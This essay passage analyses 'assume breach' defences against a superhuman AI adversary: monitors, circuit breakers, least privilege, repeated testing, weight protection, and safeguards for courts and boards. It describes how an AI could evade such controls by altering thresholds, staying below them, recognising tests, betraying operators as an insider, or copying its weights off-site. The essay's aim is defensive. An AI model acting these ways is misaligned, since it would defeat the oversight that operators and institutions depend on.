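The joke also depends on the Mossad having time for only a few targets. Suppose the world's best attackers can run 1,000 operations a year and choose among ten million companies. An average company then has a one in 10,000 chance of being a target each year. If AI lets them run a million operations a year, the chance rises to one in ten. That increase is plausible given how little the successful runs on AISI's hardened range cost. A pump maker that could once sensibly ignore the Mossad might have to defend itself against an equally capable attacker, and Mickens offered no practical defense against one.

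### Capability, power and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are much more hopeful, but they reach a position close to assume breach. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. They want to prevent capable AI from acquiring dangerous power, whereas others try to give arbitrarily powerful AI the right goals.

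Many of Narayanan and Kapoor's methods, such as least privilege, come from computer security and safety engineering. Monitors would watch for unexpected behaviour, and circuit breakers would stop an AI system when it crossed a set threshold. Designers would make the system's actions reversible where possible, and simpler, more reliable AI systems would oversee the more capable ones. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because that person would end up approving actions without properly checking them or lose out to a competitor who skipped the step.

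These are good measures, but they depend on the same four conditions as any other assume-breach measure. A circuit breaker won't stop an AI that can change the threshold or do damage while staying below it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the adversary won't be superhuman in the relevant sense. They don't think AI is, in any useful way, more intelligent than people who are using AI themselves. They expect human limits to matter in only a few real tasks. Where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say people can build narrow automatic tools and keep overall control. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

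Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. That counts against the general idea that human persuaders are close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. It doesn't quite refute the prediction, because they had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. Trying to talk an administrator into handing over a password would be a better test.

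Critics dispute the rest as well. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that AI must spread slowly, that its progress has strict speed limits and that control without alignment is enough. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts a period when problems arrive much faster than human institutions can handle them, leaving no time for slow trial and error.

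The disagreement about how quickly organizations will adopt AI matters most for assume breach. If adoption is slow, defenders will have years to learn from small failures before an AI system holds much power, but if capable AI gets wide access within months, defenders may still be investigating the first failure when a larger one occurs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative but still expect human and organizational change to set the pace. They treat alignment as one defence among many and want resilience, which they call "the most neglected component today", to become central. Resilience means surviving a failure, so it can help even when nobody has detected or evicted the intruder. A hospital that can run on paper for a week is safer from an attacker of any intelligence whose only aim is to shut down its computers.

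Resilience may not stay neglected for long. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But money doesn't help much if dependence on AI grows faster. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that AI is becoming integral to America's critical infrastructure faster than operators can guard against the risks. A utility that lets AI run its network, and then loses the staff who could run it by hand, becomes less resilient however much it spends on backups.

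### An insider that its employer can copy

Comparing AI systems to hackers makes the AI problem look easier than it is in one respect. A hacker has to find a way in from outside, while an AI system working for a company may start with a login, access to the source code and permission to change both. If that system is the adversary, the perimeter is irrelevant and the first several steps of the usual intrusion have already happened. The system may also be doing the monitoring.

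In other respects, comparing a superhuman AI to an intelligence agency like the Mossad makes defense look harder than it is. An AI system's operator, unlike the target of a spy, owns or rents the hardware its adversary runs on. The operator can pause the system, wipe its memory between tasks, limit its connections and record everything it writes. It can also decide not to deploy the system, whereas no defender can choose whether the Mossad operates.

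The operator can also run the same test on the same AI a thousand times, which nobody can do with a job applicant. If an AI would misuse an opportunity one time in 100, an operator who offered it 1,000 separate opportunities would have a 0.004% chance of seeing no misuse.

An AI that shows no misuse in 1,000 tests could still have a true misuse rate of up to about 0.3%, or as many as 3,000 misuses in a million real opportunities. This estimate holds only if the AI behaves the same way in tests as in real work. An AI that could recognize a test might pass all 1,000, which is a narrower version of Yudkowsky and Soares's objection. Looking inside the system might help, but researchers don't yet understand these models well enough to rely on it.

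A company with 10,000 employees may have one spy, and the other 9,999 might notice. If the company replaces them with 10,000 copies of one AI system, the copies all have the same dispositions, so whatever leads one to betray the company could lead all of them to. Using different models from different developers should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may share faults.

The operator's advantages also last only while the AI stays on the operator's machines. If it copies its weights to a computer elsewhere, the operator can't pause, inspect or switch off that copy. Protecting the weights therefore matters more against an AI adversary than against a human thief, because every other defence on the list depends on it.

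### Courts, regulators and boards

*Uphold Voluntarism* warns against reasoning by analogy from digital security to physical security. It argues that no wall can stop every force, but that near-perfect boundaries between programs take few resources to build. A court is even less like a computer. It can't have either kind of boundary, because its job is to listen to outsiders and sometimes change its mind in response.

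A superhuman adversary makes a breach hard to define. A useful definition might be that a court, regulator or board has been breached when somebody can steer its decisions by means its rules don't allow, such as forged evidence, blackmail or control of the software that summarizes its documents. This is harder to notice than a stolen password, because a judge deceived by a skilful forgery looks just like one persuaded by good evidence, and there may be no log from which to tell them apart.

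Least privilege carries over well, since institutions have used it for centuries. A judge can't set the budget, and a treasurer can't approve their own expenses. Requiring several votes also helps, but only if the voters form their views independently. Suppose a board has five directors, and an adversary has a 20% chance of misleading each of them. If the directors form their views separately, the chance of misleading a majority is about 6%. If all five rely on the same AI-written summary, and the adversary has a 20% chance of corrupting it, the chance rises to 20%. To keep the votes independent, the board needs some directors to read the original documents.

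Eviction applies less well to institutions. Nobody can restore a judge from a clean backup, but an appeal court can order a new trial before a different judge. That takes months or years, which in FlipIt's terms makes a clean-up very burdensome for the defender. An attack that takes little effort could therefore leave a slow court's bad decisions standing most of the time.

But slowness also protects institutions. A 30-day wait before a merger or a transfer of power takes 30 days however fast the adversary thinks, and it gives other people a chance to object. The wait is most valuable before irreversible decisions. It is much less useful if the adversary can flood the institution in the meantime, because a regulator with enough staff to examine 200 applications a year can't properly examine 20,000.

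The FlipIt game has also been applied to audits, and this version fits regulators better than most of the comparison does. A customer's move is a check that forces a cloud company back into compliance with its contract, and the company's move is a quiet lapse. If the company can predict the checks, it can lapse just after each one, so a regulator should inspect at random. Regulators can also impose fines, which FlipIt's defender cannot, and a large enough fine makes a lapse unprofitable. Fines are unlikely to deter an AI system directly, but they can give its operator a reason to watch it closely.

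None of these institutions was designed with a superhuman adversary in mind. *Security Mindset*, by someone who has attacked and defended computers professionally since 2000, says that "security doesn't happen by accident": a system has only the protections that somebody deliberately built into it. Courts and boards have protections against bribery, forgery and overconfident chairmen because they have dealt with all three before. They have had little reason to ask whether they could still do their work if every document on their computers might be false. They could find out by running a practice case in which a red team alters some of the documents and clerks check them against originals kept offline.
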